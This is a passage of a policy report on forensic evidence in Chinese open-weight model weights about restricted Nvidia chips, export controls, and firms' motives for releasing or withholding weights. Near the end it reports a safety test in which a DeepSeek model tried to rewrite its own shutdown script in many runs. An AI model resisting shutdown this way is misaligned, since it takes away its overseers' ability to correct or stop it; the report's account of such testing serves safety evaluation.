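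DePue also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the results agreed with the disclosures every time. One of them was Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra, which matched 152 cores. Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of the model's training. Zero errors in 24 models is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 12% at the 95% confidence level.

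The statistical evidence for the individual models is much stronger. DePue searched roughly 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, and estimated that the best match by chance would reach about 8 sigma. A standard approximation for the largest of N random results, √(2 ln N), gives a similar figure of 7.7 sigma. The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma, and no test that DePue reports fell below 20. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for any of the matches, though the sigma values don't rule out other hardware that arranges numbers in the same way.

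*Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press account, describes how DePue then generated the starting values for two models on real chips. Running ordinary PyTorch on a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a correlation above 0.99, and 445 of them matched bit for bit. An H100 could not reproduce them. DePue also reproduced all 13 surviving rows of Kimi K3 on a GB200.

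The Kimi K3 result also fits Kratsios's allegation from four months earlier, which named the GB300. The 152-core layout belongs to the GB200 and GB300. DePue knew about the allegations against Moonshot, but that knowledge could hardly have made 13 rows of numbers match.

### What the fingerprint leaves open

An AMD MI300X, which the United States also restricts from export to China, can reproduce the Blackwell layouts if configured to use 148 or 152 of its processing units. DePue confirmed this, then looked for small differences in how the two manufacturers' chips carry out the same calculation. The chips would give different results for 377 values in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 cases and AMD's in none, which rules out the AMD chip as the source of that model's layouts.

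The test was inconclusive for the other five. DePue considers AMD very unlikely, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. The AMD chip is also restricted, so a developer that proved it had used one would still have to explain where it came from.

A developer could generate a model's starting values on one system and train the model on another. Owen points out that the news site TechCrunch described the models as trained on restricted chips, which is more than the fingerprint can prove. This was partly due to DePue's wording. DePue describes six models in the main findings that "read as Blackwell-trained", but cautions in the summary that the fingerprint supports this inference "without proving" it.

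The inference is more reasonable because the fingerprint matched the disclosed hardware for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. Developers therefore seem to usually start and train a model on the same type of chip. But developers who disclose their hardware may not be typical of those who have a reason to hide it.

The fingerprint doesn't show where the chips were. The official who spoke to Reuters said DeepSeek's chips were in China, while Kratsios said Moonshot had gained access to its chips in Thailand. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP before the November rule that US controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it". A prosecutor would need shipping records, rental contracts or witnesses to show that someone had broken the law.

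To estimate the size of the clusters, DePue estimated each model's training compute from its active parameters and training tokens, then calculated how many chips could supply it in two to three months (six to eight weeks for V4-Flash) at 35% of their full speed. A run twice as long would have needed half as many chips. The same method gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. That match is encouraging, but it is only one check, on an older generation of hardware.

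Published estimates also differ. Antipov puts Kimi K3 at about 4,500 chips, 50% more than the top of the table's 2,000–3,000 range. Using a price of roughly $70,000 per chip, DePue values the largest cluster at $150 million to $200 million and all five together at more than half a billion dollars. These figures are considerably less certain than the fingerprints because they depend on the assumption that each developer trained its model on the type of chip that created the starting values.

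**Independent confirmation.** DePue published code and samples of the weights so that others could repeat some of the tests. Jones (2026), in *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, notes that releasing code is not the same as an independent replication. Antipov wrote on November 16 that nobody had independently confirmed all the findings. Jones also cites a warning in PyTorch's documentation that the same seed may give different results on different hardware or software versions. The H100's failure to reproduce the rows therefore needs careful interpretation, since a wrong setting could also have caused it. A wrong setting is much less likely to explain the B300's 445 perfect matches.

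The finding is also unusually easy to check, because the weights are public and anyone can rent a B300 and run the code to see whether the 445 rows match.

### How companies and governments responded

The four developers seem to have said little. Сизов's (2026) Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's story, *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, includes no reply from any of them. Silence makes sense for a company in this position, because a denial would invite further tests, and explaining that the chips were rented abroad would draw attention to whoever had rented them out.

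On November 16, four days after the DePue report, the Commerce Department announced the new rule on overseas data centers that serve Chinese companies. The report may not have prompted the rule, since officials would almost certainly have needed more than four days to write it. Chinese use of rented chips was already a concern in Washington, and Reuters had reported on November 12 that Chinese companies were scrambling to secure overseas computing capacity.

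Whatever prompted the rule, it hurt Chinese AI companies. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an analyst's estimate that overseas data centers supply roughly 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese firms. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned that a future generation of the company's Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, and told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its data center plans. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data center that would serve ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

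None of these three companies is among the four that DePue linked to Blackwell, and the newest Tencent and Alibaba models that DePue could read match Hopper. When a government responds to evidence about a few developers by restricting all of them, each has less incentive to keep its weights private, because it still faces restrictions prompted by what others published. A developer might even conclude that publishing its own weights would do it little further harm. But the rule may hurt two of the named companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, more than most. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, considers them especially vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from their Chinese rivals.

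Congress put most of its pressure on Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had briefly left in November after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the United States suspects of smuggling chips to China. On December 3 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as Mollman and Feldman reported in *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) says this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China, an idea that had been dismissed as "far-fetched" a year earlier.

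Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls and that the chips were diverted after Nvidia sold them to computer manufacturers. He also described Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia technology that helps verify where chips are, but conceded that not every customer or country would accept it. Such location data would supply much of what the fingerprint lacks, because an investigator who knew that a model began on GB200 chips, and where most of those chips were, would have far fewer places to look.

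DePue's findings had little visible influence on the senators. In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of smuggling and of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, but he did not mention evidence from model weights (*Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Hendrix, 2026). The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he fails to appear on December 17, and one senator called for subpoenas of Nvidia's board. A Justice Department official told Mollman and Feldman that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

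As of December 6, none of the four developers appears to have faced a penalty based on the fingerprints. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes a Department of Homeland Security order, issued before DePue's report, that bars DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian procurement.

Chinese developers may also have to worry about their own government. Beijing has urged Chinese companies to use domestic chips and withheld approval for about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips to enter from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report that Kok and colleagues cite. Ferreira says Moonshot circumvented Chinese import controls as well as American export controls. If so, a Blackwell fingerprint is evidence that a company ignored its own government's wishes, and Beijing can punish a Chinese company far more directly than Washington can.

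### Did the discovery deter anyone?

Public suspicion alone did not stop DeepSeek or Moonshot from publishing models before November 12. DeepSeek published V4 two months after an American official accused it in the press. Moonshot published K3 about a week after Kratsios's accusation, and K3.1-Pro in November, while the controversy over Nvidia's sales was growing.

A developer can only be deterred by evidence it knows about, and DeepSeek may not have realized that its starting values would identify a chip. The American official had expected the company to remove telltale signs, but hundreds of rows in V4-Flash were intact down to the last bit. Perhaps DeepSeek removed other signs and overlooked these, in which case we can learn almost nothing from V4 about whether hardware fingerprints deter developers. Or perhaps it didn't care, which would make V4 good evidence that they don't. We can't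 tell from the weights which explanation is right.

The accusations also reduced what DeepSeek and Moonshot stood to lose by publishing. The US government already believed that both companies were using Blackwell chips, so the weights mostly added public evidence for that belief. DePue mentions earlier allegations only against these two companies, which suggests that the fingerprint was the first public sign of Blackwell chips at MiniMax and Ant Group. Publishing therefore increased their risk of detection more, and their next release decisions should be more informative about whether scrutiny discourages release.

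DeepSeek's next release after the report, on December 2, included no new weights. 崔 (2026), in *DeepSeek再开源，这次又突破了什么？*, describes it as the code DeepSeek uses to run its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The code contains no starting values that could reveal a training chip. The release may even be good publicity, since it shows that a leading Chinese developer can serve large numbers of users on Chinese hardware. A day later, DeepSeek published a risk policy that reaffirms its commitment to open weights but requires separate approval for each such release, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

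Even if none of the four companies had published new weights between November 12 and December 6, that would prove little. The most recent gaps between major releases were about two months at MiniMax and Ant Group, four at Moonshot and six at DeepSeek. If each company released models at random at those average rates, the chance that all four published nothing in a given 24-day period would be about one in three. A release during those weeks would also prove little, because the company might have committed to it before the report came out.

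Better evidence should come in the first half of 2027. DePue estimates that the main training run for one of these models takes two to three months, with further training and testing afterward. Many models due for release early in the year therefore already had their starting values when the report appeared, and their developers now know that such values can be traced. If they publish the weights with a Blackwell fingerprint intact, they are evidently willing to accept the exposure. They might instead remove the traces first, which would mean the discovery changed how they publish but didn't stop them.

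If the four named companies offer their new models only through an API, the reason could be fear of forensic evidence, a change in Chinese policy or the pursuit of profit. Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun could be a rough comparison group, since their newest readable models match Hopper and they have less to fear from this particular test. If these five keep publishing while the other four stop, that would suggest deterrence.

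The comparison is flawed, however, because the November rule affects the two groups differently. Ho expects Tencent and Alibaba to cope best with the shortage of computing power, because they invested early in domestic data centers, and Moonshot and MiniMax to cope worst. Those two may release fewer models in 2027 simply because they can't train as many. The share of new models that each company publishes with open weights would therefore be a better measure of deterrence than the number of releases.

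## What do firms and governments gain from open-weight release?

Chinese companies that publish their models' weights gain foreign customers who would otherwise avoid them, the use of computing power they don't own, and attention from investors and recruits. The Chinese government gains influence abroad and help for its chip industry. There is good evidence that many people use the published models, but much less evidence that the developers make money from them.

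### Reputation and trust

Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Its leaders reconsidered after DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 and became famous almost overnight. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said the company had realized that it could become well known by publishing a model and still earn money from its API and other deals (Cheung and Wang, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

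People still pay for API access to models with free weights, because running a large model is expensive. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need 20 of them to hold the weights, plus engineers to keep them running. Many people who try a model because it is free will therefore pay for API access, and the model's developer is an obvious company to buy it from.

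Open-weight release seems to have helped Zhipu attract customers. Liu and Osawa report in *China's AI Lab Zhipu Weighs Custom Chip* that demand has grown so much that the company is considering designing its own chip. But Zhipu's models also improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how many customers came because the weights were free.

Once several companies give away good models, a closed competitor has less to offer. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of proprietary models, but the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 (Meinhardt, Nong et al., *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025).

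Li's second reason for publishing was that Zhipu could not otherwise enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". An American business that uses a Chinese API sends its data to a Chinese company, which can also cut off the service. If the business has the weights, it can run the model on servers it trusts. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the US Entity List in January 2025, but the listing restricts what Americans can sell to Zhipu and does not stop them from downloading its models.

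Airbnb told congressional investigators that it runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb also said it had never paid a Chinese model developer. Publishing the weights won Alibaba a prominent American user it might not have reached through an API, but no direct revenue.

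### Other companies' chips

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscribers within days. The company said demand was "close to the limits of our current capacity", according to *Chinese Startup Moonshot's Kimi K3 AI Model Halts New Subscription* (2026). On July 27 it published the weights, which allowed other companies to take on customers it lacked the capacity to serve.

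More than ten companies did so within weeks. *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始“海外收租”了*, an article from Tencent's technology news service (腾讯科技), lists Together AI, Fireworks and DigitalOcean among them. Some companies that sell access to K3 only pass requests along, but many run the model on their own chips and pay for the computing behind each answer.

Moonshot has tried to collect a share of what these hosts earn. The license for its earlier K2 model required only that very large users display the model's name. Under the K3 license, a company that sells access to models needs a separate commercial agreement if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over 12 months. In August, Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google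 over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage, but Moonshot had already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud companies.

If a host sold $100 million of K3 services on those terms, Moonshot would receive $30 million without running any chips. It would make more by selling the same services through its own API if its running costs were below $70 million, but a company with no spare chips can't make those sales.

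People disagree about how much the chip shortage explains Chinese open-weight releases in general. Kotasthane and colleagues think it is a minor factor. They note that Chinese cloud providers have idle capacity, and that Alibaba, which has more computing infrastructure than any other Chinese company, also publishes the most models. Smaller companies with fewer chips have often tried to keep their models closed.

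The Alibaba comparison is weaker than it looks because companies can release open weights for different reasons. Alibaba rents out computing, so it benefits when people need somewhere to run a free model, while Moonshot benefits when someone else runs it. Idle chips in one company's data center may also be too slow for a model as large as K3, or in the wrong country. In *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argues that limited computing makes open release more attractive but doesn't fully explain it. That seems right, at least for Moonshot.

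The November 2026 US rule on overseas data centers probably increases this gain, because a Chinese developer that can rent fewer chips abroad has more reason to let foreign companies serve its model on their own chips.

### Investment, hiring and lower prices

MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its share price doubled on the first day of trading. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, treats this as evidence that widely downloaded models help new companies attract capital, staff and customers. Moonshot had raised more than $5.5 billion by July and reached a valuation of $30 billion, according to a Chinese financial news report, *Moonshot因Kimi火爆暂停订阅 300亿估值冲刺香港IPO* (中财网, 2026).

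Investors may have been paying for the quality of the models rather than their openness. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more while keeping their best models closed. A little-known company has more to gain from publishing its weights, because thousands of developers will test a free model and talk about it.

The evidence that open-weight release helps with hiring is mostly testimony. Meinhardt and colleagues note that researchers at Chinese companies see publishing as a way to gain credibility with peers abroad. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that open source was more cultural than commercial and that contributing to it earned the company respect. That respect probably helps with recruitment, but there don't seem to be any figures for how much.

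A company can also publish weights to reduce what its competitors can charge. Kotasthane and colleagues point out that its model only needs to be good enough for most customers. In early 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a combined index of benchmarks. Luong reports that Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens, while GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. One venture investor estimated that switching to Chinese models was cutting Indian startups' AI costs by "an order of magnitude."

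A low API price would put pressure on competitors even if the weights stayed private. Publishing the weights adds competition between hosts, any of which can offer the same model for less. But prices can fall only so far. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that free weights save a company the cost of research but not the cost of running the model, which grows with every request. Several of K3's hosts charge about the same as Moonshot's own $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

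Closed developers can still charge a premium for their newest models, as Kotasthane and colleagues acknowledge. Open-weight release probably hurts them most in routine work such as summarizing support calls, where a cheaper model is good enough. Releasing weights to undercut rivals is also an odd strategy for a company that depends on API sales, since lower prices reduce its own income too.

### How much of this turns into revenue?

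The best revenue evidence comes from Alibaba. Its cloud revenue grew 34% year on year in the quarter that ended in September 2025, and its AI-related revenue more than doubled. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute much of this growth to developers who build on free Qwen models and pay for Alibaba's servers. The figures are consistent with that explanation, but they cover all of Alibaba's cloud customers, including those who would have come anyway and those who use its closed models, so they can't show how much the free weights contributed.

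Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that companies like his can profit from open models because they also sell the infrastructure, while companies that only develop models struggle to. Consistent with this, the House committees that investigated Airbnb's use of Qwen concluded that leading Chinese developers were running heavy losses with support from state funds and subsidized computing. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) describes the K3 license as part of a wider effort to become profitable.

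Meinhardt and colleagues considered the long-term prospects of these business models uncertain in December 2025, and they still are. Moonshot's revenue-sharing plan is the clearest attempt to turn foreign use into income, but it relies on American cloud companies, which are more exposed to pressure from the US government than almost any other customers. If they refuse to sign, Moonshot will lose much of the income, though it will still have the fame.

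### What adoption figures measure

Adoption is easier to document than revenue. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for open models, and American developers for 15.8%, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites a later full-year figure of 41% for Chinese developers' share, which the House committees repeat. The two percentages may not cover the same set of models, so the share may not have more than doubled.

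Download totals don't measure how many people use a model. One automated system can download the same file hundreds of times, while a company like Airbnb can download a model once and use it for millions of conversations. The totals also exclude downloads from other platforms and requests to an API. Most importantly for this report, they are weak evidence about frontier models. The most downloaded model in late 2025 was a small one that ByteDance had adapted from a Qwen model to write captions for videos.

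Luong counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face, the most of any model family. A derivative is a modified copy that someone has uploaded, so each one is evidence of at least some use of the weights. But the count includes compressed copies and merged models as well as serious adaptations, and it leaves out versions that businesses keep private.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, comes closer to measuring actual use. Open Chinese models rose from 1.2% of that traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. But OpenRouter's customers like to compare models and prices, so they may choose cheap models more often than other users do.

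These measures all agree, so there is little doubt that people outside China use Chinese models heavily. But we can't infer from them how much of that use would disappear if developers stopped publishing their strongest models.

### The House chairmen's report

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies that use Chinese models. The committees examined Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compared American companies' use of these models to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove.

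DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 Chinese model families, which the company defined as at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a model from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

The report makes 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal systems, from work on federal contracts, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. They also want a national effort to build American open models, a standard for recording where a model came from, and a list of the AI components in each product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*; Bot Mutiny). These proposals are not law, and they would still let Airbnb use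 Qwen for customer support that was unrelated to a federal contract.

If Congress adopted the limits, Chinese developers would gain less from publishing weights. But the limits depend on a model's country of origin, not on the chips used to train it, so they would give no company a reason to hide traces of the chips it used. The standard for recording a model's origin might matter more for weight forensics, because contractors would want to know whether a supplier's model descends from a Chinese one, and someone would have to check.

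The chairmen worry that American companies will become dependent on Chinese models. DoorDash's answers suggest this is true in some cases. The company said replacing one model, which is part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Chinese developers can therefore easily lose the customers they win with free weights.

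### Why American and European companies publish

American policy also favors open models. Daniels and Dohmen (2026) observe in *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* that the American and Chinese governments' AI action plans both call for open models. The House chairmen want them for commercial reasons as well. In the ranking their committees consulted, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

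Most of the leading American developers still keep their best models closed. OpenAI published gpt-oss in 2025, and Google has open models too, but Krywko notes that both companies reserve their strongest models for services they control. An open model presumably lets OpenAI reach developers who want to use their own computers, without giving away the models its customers pay for. In December 2025, gpt-oss was the highest-ranked American open model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, but twenty-two releases from five Chinese companies ranked above it.

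Nvidia has a different reason to publish its Nemotron models. It sells chips that anyone running a large model needs. It hardly matters to Nvidia whether the model is its own, which may be why it built some Nemotron models on Alibaba's Qwen. Amazon's reason is probably similar, since it rents out computing power. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model on December 3, 2026, was about six months behind the best closed models.

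Mistral, a French company, sells models that customers can run on their own servers. Self-hosting appeals to European businesses and governments that don't want to depend on an American cloud provider, and to American businesses that don't want to depend on a Chinese API. Mistral Large 3 was the only model from outside the United States and China among the top 25 open models on Chatbot Arena in December 2025.

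In March 2024, when Moonshot's models were still closed, its founder Yang Zhilin said that it would probably be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it, and that "it's the laggards who might do that" (quoted in Kotasthane and colleagues). By August 2025 Moonshot had published K2, and Yang said that releasing the weights helped find customers who would build specialized products on the model.

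The pattern has held up fairly well. Leading companies tend to sell access to their models, while companies that are behind, or that sell chips and computing, are more willing to publish the weights. If Yang is right, a Chinese developer that caught up with the best American models might stop publishing its weights for commercial reasons, even if it did not fear investigators.

### What the Chinese government gains

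**Influence abroad.** In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that aims to help developing countries use AI. President Xi Jinping promised 5,000 training places for people from those countries. Cheung and Wang say the organization resembles the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, but offers access to models instead of loans. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt the models will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms" that come with them.

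It is too early to tell whether this will happen. Singapore's national AI program built a recent model on Qwen, but that doesn't oblige Singapore to adopt Chinese rules. Published weights also give Beijing less leverage than an API would, because a government that has downloaded a model could keep using it after a quarrel with China, losing only updates and technical help. That independence is much of the attraction for countries that adopt these models.

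**Demand for domestic chips.** Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, which makes it hard for competitors to sell theirs. When a popular model's weights are public, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware and software to it without asking the developer. Liang has said that Chinese products are rapidly reducing Nvidia's software advantage, but also that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

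Chinese government agencies, banks and military units can run a downloaded model on computers with no outside connection and train it further on classified data. Nobody can cut off their access. Cheung and Wang see this as a reason open models suit Beijing's idea of national security, even though everyone else can download them too.

Open-weight release is one way Chinese companies respond to their shortage of compute. Liang told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power. Four American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers, although another estimate cited by Luong puts Chinese spending as high as $98 billion. If Chinese companies publish their models, each can build on the others' work without repeating the most expensive training. Foreign developers also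 contribute improvements.

Luong adds that a manufacturer can adapt a small open model to inspect its products, then use data from the production line to improve the model. One factory in Guangdong cut its equipment repair rate by 20% and saved more than 1 million renminbi ($140,000) a year with an AI inspection system. Such savings are modest for one factory but could add up across China's many factories.

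Some of these gains don't require public release. Alibaba could give its weights to Huawei under a private contract, and the Chinese government could presumably require a company to hand its weights to the army. Publishing is simpler, and it reaches small companies that would never get a private contract. It also has few substitutes as a way to gain influence abroad and help from foreign developers.

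### Does Beijing direct the releases?

The House chairmen describe open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They cite an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Luong calls the approach "state-directed" and lists support including subsidized electricity for data centers and money from the governments of Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* interprets Xi's call for openness and sharing in his Shanghai speech as a direct commitment to open models.

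Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets the same speech more cautiously. Xi's phrase about openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, before today's language models existed, and Xi also called in the speech for secure and controllable AI. Webster argues that Beijing must consider the risk of the releases acceptable so far, since it could stop them, but that it hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. Officials have discussed limits on the most advanced models with several companies.

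The companies' behavior supports the view that they choose for themselves. ByteDance keeps its main models closed, and Alibaba publishes most of its models but not all. Zhipu and Baidu changed course after seeing what a competitor had gained. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the government had a part in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They also doubt that Beijing could have coordinated the hundreds of Chinese developers active until recently. In their account, the government recognized that the releases were useful and encouraged them, but didn't start them.

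This explanation seems the most plausible, and it is compatible with most of the evidence for government direction, because a government can subsidize something that companies were already doing for their own reasons. Meinhardt and colleagues also conclude that state support has been substantial but not the only cause.

Whether the company or Beijing decides on release affects how far forensic scrutiny could discourage it. A company that decides for itself will consider how American penalties would affect its business. If Beijing decided, it could tell the company to publish and compensate it for the damage, or forbid publication to avoid a diplomatic dispute that the company would not have worried about.

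### Which gains depend on the strongest model?

A developer could publish an older or smaller model and keep its best one private, and much of the practical benefit would remain. Airbnb needs a model that can answer questions about bookings, not one that can do advanced mathematics, and the most downloaded models tend to be small. Luong cites Nvidia researchers who argue that small models can handle most of the tasks in AI agents at a tenth to a thirtieth of the cost.

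| Gain | Would an older or smaller model also bring it? |
|---|---|
| Fame, investment and recruits | Only in part, because the attention goes to models near the frontier |
| Trust of foreign buyers | Yes for routine work, but not for tasks that need the best model |
| Revenue from outside hosts | Some, until customers switch to something better |
| Customers for the developer's own cloud | Mostly |
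| Pressure on competitors' prices | Yes for routine work, with little effect on their newest models |
| Influence in developing countries | Most of the practical help, but less of the prestige |
| Demand for domestic chips | Mostly, if the model's design resembles that of newer ones |
| Offline use by government and the military | Partly, and the developer could supply a stronger model privately |
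| Data from factories | Yes |

Alibaba could therefore withhold its strongest models and lose fairly little, since small Qwen models already bring people to its cloud. Moonshot would find this much harder because it has no large cloud business and became famous for publishing a model that came close to the best American ones. Hosts agree to share revenue because their customers want K3 in particular. If Moonshot published only last year's model, those customers could switch to a better model released by a competitor.

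## What has made developers withhold weights so far?

Developers that keep weights private have mostly cited safety or wanted the API revenue, and Chinese officials have discussed limits on releases. None of the reasons reported for Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek or MiniMax involves evidence about chips. But a company that feared such evidence would be unlikely to say so, so its behavior is more informative than its statements. Developers' behavior so far gives little sign of a hidden motive, although two of the companies linked to Blackwell chips became more cautious in December 2026.

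### Keeping the best model to sell

Alibaba publishes most of its Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only through its API. Cheung and Wang recount Chinese press reports from January 2026 that the company's technical team wanted to release weights in full, while management put more emphasis on API revenue. The disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then the chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud.

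A leaked dispute is usually better evidence of motive than a press release, though this account is second-hand. The commercial explanation also fits Alibaba's business, because its small free models already bring customers to its cloud and it can charge for its strongest model. Fear of forensic evidence is a poor explanation, because the dispute came ten months before anyone had shown that weights could reveal which chip was used.

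ByteDance keeps the weights of its Doubao models closed. Its reason is less well documented, but a company with hugely popular apps has less need for the publicity that an open-weight model brings. Because the weights are closed, outsiders can't check them for a Blackwell fingerprint.

Meta published the weights of its Llama models but withheld those of Muse Spark, which it launched in April 2026. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that Meta could give Llama away because its business wasn't selling access to models. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), he cited safety and wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Competition probably also mattered, since rivals such as DeepSeek had been building on Llama for free. Meta buys its chips openly in the United States, so a hardware fingerprint can't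 explain the change.

### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. In it, the company reaffirms its commitment to open weights but sets out when it would keep a model's weights private. According to ChinaTechNews, publishing weights and offering a model through DeepSeek's website or API require separate approvals, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its API doesn't automatically qualify for download.

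The main reason for the separation is that a developer can put safeguards around a model on its own servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but these don't come with the downloaded file. DeepSeek therefore plans to turn the safeguards off when it tests any model it wants to publish. About a week earlier, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization, had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them.

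The tests cover four kinds of risk:

- cyberattacks
- chemical and biological weapons
- harmful manipulation, such as deceiving large numbers of people
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably correct the model or shut it down

DeepSeek assesses more than what a model can do. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that the company distinguishes models that can deceive people from models that also tend to. It also considers the resources a model could use and the setting where people would run it. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) adds that DeepSeek tests whether its countermeasures work.

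For each kind of risk, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models, then places it in one of three tiers based on the result.

| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | DeepSeek analyzes the model against its red lines, reduces the risks, considers a phased release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
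| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | DeepSeek also documents internally that the remaining risk is far enough below the red lines |

Suppose the strongest open model scores 60 on a test of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model would be L1 with a score of 55, L2 with 70 and L3 with 85. A real classification would be less mechanical, because DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits. DeepSeek applies the tiers to each risk area separately, so a model with mediocre overall scores could reach L3 and trigger the strictest conditions if it was unusually good at hacking.

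The red lines are levels of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, taken from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Guancha's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) describes five types of red line across the four areas. Each takes account of where people would use the model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. 凤凰网科技 reports that if the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek may pause the release, switch to a different version of the model or remove the dangerous capabilities.

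Because the tiers are relative, DeepSeek's obligations depend on what its competitors publish. If another company released an open model that scored 72 on the hacking test, DeepSeek's 70-point model would drop from L2 to L1 and no longer need the committee's approval. But if several developers stopped publishing strong models, more of DeepSeek's models would count as L2 and need approval. One company's fear of exposure could therefore slow another company's releases, even if the second company had nothing to hide.

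Outsiders can't easily check how DeepSeek applies its policy. Future model cards, the documents that accompany a release, are supposed to state which risks DeepSeek evaluated and why it published the model. But the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of safety margins, and a model it withholds may never get a model card. The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and the security, legal, policy and product teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. The committee could reject a release because its lawyers were worried about export controls, and the public would hear only that the safety margin was too small.

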